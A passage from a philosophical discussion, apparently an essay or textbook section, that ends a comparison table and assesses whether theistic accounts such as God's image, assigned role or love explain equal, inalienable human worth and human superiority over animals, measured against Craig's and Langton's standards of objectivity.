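| Being a person as God is | Yes, if being a person matters | Yes, if it doesn't come in degrees | Only if people remain persons without using their reason | Yes |
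| A role that God assigns | Only if a role adds worth | Yes, if everyone holds the same role | Yes, unless God withdraws the role | By Craig's standard |
| God's desire for friendship | Only if the honour adds worth | Yes, if God honours everyone equally | Yes, if God's desire lasts | By Craig's standard |

These accounts are most successful at explaining why people have equal worth and can't lose it, which is where the naturalist's appeal to abilities was weakest. A stroke can destroy a woman's power to reason, but it can't make God stop loving her or take away her place in his plan. The accounts are less successful at explaining why human beings have greater worth than other animals, which is the subject of Craig's comparison with rats.

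Worth that comes from God's love or God's appointment doesn't depend on human opinion, so it meets Craig's standard of objectivity. It fails Langton's stricter standard because it depends on God's attitudes. Worth that comes from likeness to God meets both standards, since a son resembles his father whatever either of them thinks.

Several entries in the table also depend on more than theism. Belief in one all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good creator doesn't imply that he made people in his image, put them in charge of the earth or wants their friendship. Craig takes the first two claims from Genesis. A theist who doesn't accept Genesis could believe that God cares equally about every creature that can suffer, and that people are no more valuable than rats.
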